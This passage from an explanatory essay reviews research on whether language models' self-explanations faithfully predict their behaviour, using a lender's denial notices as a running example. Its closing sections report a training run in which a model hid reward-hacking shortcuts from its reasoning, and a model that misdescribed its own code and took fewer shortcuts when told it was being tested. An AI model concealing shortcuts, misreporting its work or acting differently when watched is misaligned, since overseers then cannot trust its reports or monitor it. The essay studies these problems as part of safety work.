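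Explanations helped both people and model judges, but the best test questions depended on the judge. Changing a key word usually produced the largest gains for the weaker judge. Changing words such as "all" was among the best choices for the stronger one. On average, accuracy rose by about 0.30 for the weaker judge and 0.15 for the stronger one.

The stronger judge had less room to improve because it predicted more answers correctly without explanations. On questions with added background facts, for example, it started at 63% and the weaker judge at 41%. Scores below 50% on yes-or-no questions suggest that judges could decline to guess and that unanswered questions counted as wrong. If so, some of the improvement may have come from explanations leading the judges to answer more often. Hase and Bansal's human experiment avoided this problem by requiring an answer to every question.

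Researchers use model judges because each explanation needs several predictions, and paying people to make them is expensive. Chen and colleagues tested whether models could reasonably replace people by measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the questions that require several steps of reasoning, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.50), while GPT-3 agreed with people less (0.34).

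On a second task, picking the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other (0.30 versus 0.27). This offers limited reassurance, because the people hardly agreed at all. Chen and colleagues kept human judges for the first task and used GPT-4 for the second.

The best model judge may not be the best substitute for a person. A very capable judge may predict so well without an explanation that the explanation barely helps it, even if it would have taught an ordinary loan applicant a lot. The judge may also notice a subtle clue that the applicant would miss. To find out whether its notices help applicants, the lender should at least compare a sample of the judge's predictions with predictions made by applicants.

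### Unusual behaviour is harder to explain

Mayne and colleagues used questions with a fixed format and a short list of possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues instead collected odd behaviour from realistic conversations. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for something unexpected in a model's responses and then ran 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code contained a function with two inputs named "max" and "min", which Gemma wrongly treated as the limits of the result. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

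The researchers used cases like this to test whether a model's own explanation would help a judge predict the effect of each change. The explanations didn't help any of the five judges, for either of the two Qwen models tested. The researchers suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because of the task. A model can use ordinary medical reasoning to explain a diagnosis, but no ordinary reasoning explains why the name of an input would mislead it.

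Tools that read a model's internal activity were no more helpful. The researchers gave a judge three of them, including sparse autoencoders, and none improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the cause had led to the behaviour.

### Training models to explain themselves

Since a simulation test produces a score, developers can train models to improve it. Hase and Potts's method, counterfactual simulation training, works as follows:

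1. The model answers a question and an altered version of it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning for the original question and predicts the answer to the altered one.
3. If the prediction is correct, the reasoning becomes a good example. If not, it becomes a bad example, and the model rewrites it to mention what really influenced the answer.
4. Training makes the good examples more likely and the bad ones less likely.

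On questions with planted cues, the training raised the G-mean of a model that monitored the reasoning by about 35 points. On more general questions, it improved prediction accuracy by only about 2 points. A developer who tested only on questions with planted cues would greatly overestimate how much the training had achieved.

The method also failed to carry over to cues that counted against an answer instead of for it. It doesn't make a model less likely to follow a cue, either. After successful training, a model might follow the Stanford professor's opinion as often as before but mention it in its explanations. That would still be useful to the lender, which can't correct a problem it doesn't know about.

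Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on explanations from their investigations. The models' explanations improved the predictions of weaker judges but worsened those of stronger judges. The explanations gave specific causes with great confidence, but these were often wrong. Stronger judges could already predict well from the conversation alone, so a false explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

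Hint tests also gave mixed results. After training, the larger model's accuracy in saying whether a cue had mattered rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model had almost never said that the user's opinion influenced its answer. After training, it said so 84% of the time when the opinion had mattered and 82% of the time when it hadn't, so training had changed what the model said about itself without teaching it to tell the two situations apart.

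Training on yes-or-no questions worked much better. Before training, the smaller model always said that its answer would change without the user's opinion. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and only 9% of those where it was false. But this kind of question is useful only to someone who already suspects a cause, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could remove the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes. Explanations are most valuable when they name a cause that nobody had thought of, which the researchers had more trouble teaching models to do.

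### Does predictive value amount to faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps people predict what the model will do in similar cases. This is reasonable if a faithful explanation is one that accurately describes the model's behaviour, but less convincing if it is one that describes the process behind that behaviour. An explanation of the lender's formula would pass the test even if the lender had switched to the stored list of scores mentioned earlier.

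An explanation can also help with predictions by describing the task instead of the model. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* that this is a particular risk with familiar tables of data, such as those about income. A judge that knows which people tend to earn more can predict an accurate model's outputs without learning anything about the model. NSG removes some of this effect by subtracting what the predictor can do without the explanation. Some remains because an explanation may remind the predictor of medical or economic facts it would otherwise have overlooked. The success of explanations borrowed from other models suggests this happens often.

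Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by using models with unusual goals. They trained three models to play a survival game: one to look for diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game is not enough to predict what a pacifist player will do. A language model then explained the players' choices, so these were not self-explanations. Explanations from the best existing method led to correct predictions only 20% of the time. For a plain language model the figure was 14%, although its explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency. Accuracy rose to 46% when the system checked each claim against the player's behaviour before giving its explanation. A lender could check its notices in the same way, by changing each stated reason and running the application again.

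An explanation can also be faithful without helping the judge. The judge may already know what it says, or may be too weak to use it. Other tests don't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, scored self-explanations with two published measures and found that the measures could disagree substantially about which explanations were the most faithful.

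It seems best to treat a positive NSG as evidence that a model's explanations contain some true information about how it behaves, on average and on questions like those in the test. A plausibility rating can't show this. But a positive NSG doesn't justify relying on any single explanation, especially as at least one in twenty explanations misled every predictor. Mayne and colleagues also leave open whether the results would hold for a model with a reason to hide what it is doing.

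### What happens when developers penalise the reasoning

Training can reward a model for leaving information out of its stated reasoning. Developers reward models for solving problems, but models sometimes earn the reward by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut, a developer might penalise that reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

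In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google found evidence that the model took shortcuts without mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

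Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The 61% figure is based on a count of words, so it doesn't mean that the model admitted to 61% fewer shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the model would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of only about 10%. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

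Hase and Potts's training also changes what a model writes, but it rewards reasoning that leads to correct predictions, including admissions of influence. Google accidentally penalized such admissions. Developers who plan to use reasoning as evidence may improve it by rewarding it for being informative, but they can destroy its value if they reward it for looking good.

### What current system cards measure

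AI companies publish system cards or safety reports that describe how they tested a new model. Karvonen and colleagues discuss two from Anthropic, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In both, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for things the model had not put into words, such as awareness that it was being tested. Nobody knows the right answer in these cases, so it is hard to judge how far to trust the tools, and Anthropic therefore qualifies most of its examples. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon gives the rate of silent shortcuts described above, but only for the small training run.

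Newer models may make such tests harder to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 misdescribed some of its own programming solutions. Its descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences were large enough to change what the code did. On a task designed to encourage shortcuts, the model took one 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. These were quick experiments, which peralice calls very tentative. Mayne and colleagues also saw occasional signs that models had noticed they were being tested.

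None of these figures measures how well a model's denial notices predict its decisions. The lender could measure this by taking pairs of real applications that differ in one or two facts and testing how much the notice for one helps people predict the decision on the other. It should give the model each application as it would any other, with nothing in the prompt to suggest a test.
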